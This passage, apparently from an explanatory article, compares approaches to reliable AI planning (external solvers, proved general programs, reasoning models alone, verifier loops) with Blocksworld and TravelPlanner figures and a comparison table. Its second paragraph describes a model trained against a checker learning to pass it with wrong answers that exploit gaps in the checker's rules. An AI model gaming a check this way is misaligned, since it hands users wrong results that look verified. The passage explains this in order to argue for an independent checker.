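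Training makes correct answers more likely, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview was right 97.8% of the time, which still leaves 13 wrong plans in 600, all of which VAL would reject. When a generator is this reliable, most rejected problems should need only one or two more attempts, so the guarantee takes little extra computing. Checking can also be more efficient than giving the model more time to think. Bhat and colleagues report that an early version of *interwhen* with external verifiers was more accurate than methods that use more computing on each answer, and four times as efficient.

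A checker helps less at inference if the developer has already trained the model against it. Training rewards any answer that passes, including wrong ones that exploit a gap in the checker's rules, and the same checker will accept those answers again. A second checker that wasn't used in training, such as a new set of tests, could catch some of them.

### The approaches side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different problem sets, so they illustrate each approach but don't rank them.

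| Approach | Accuracy | Cost | Guarantee | Suitable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, after translation | All 600 small Blocksworld problems; 234 of 360 competition-level tasks | Often seconds on one processor, plus the translation | Answers obey the translated rules; can prove that no answer exists | Those that fit the solver's language and leave little unsaid |
| General program with a proof | Proofs for 12 of 13 domains | 9 to 54 minutes once per domain, then very little | A valid plan for every problem that meets the stated constraints | Domains with a simple general strategy |
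| Reasoning model alone | 245 of 360 competition-level tasks | Large graphics processors for every problem | None | Anything a user can describe |
| Verifier loop | GPT-4: 82% of small Blocksworld problems; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 25% of TravelPlanner | Often several model calls per problem, plus writing the critics | Answers obey the critics' rules, but the loop may return none | Those whose rules a program can test |
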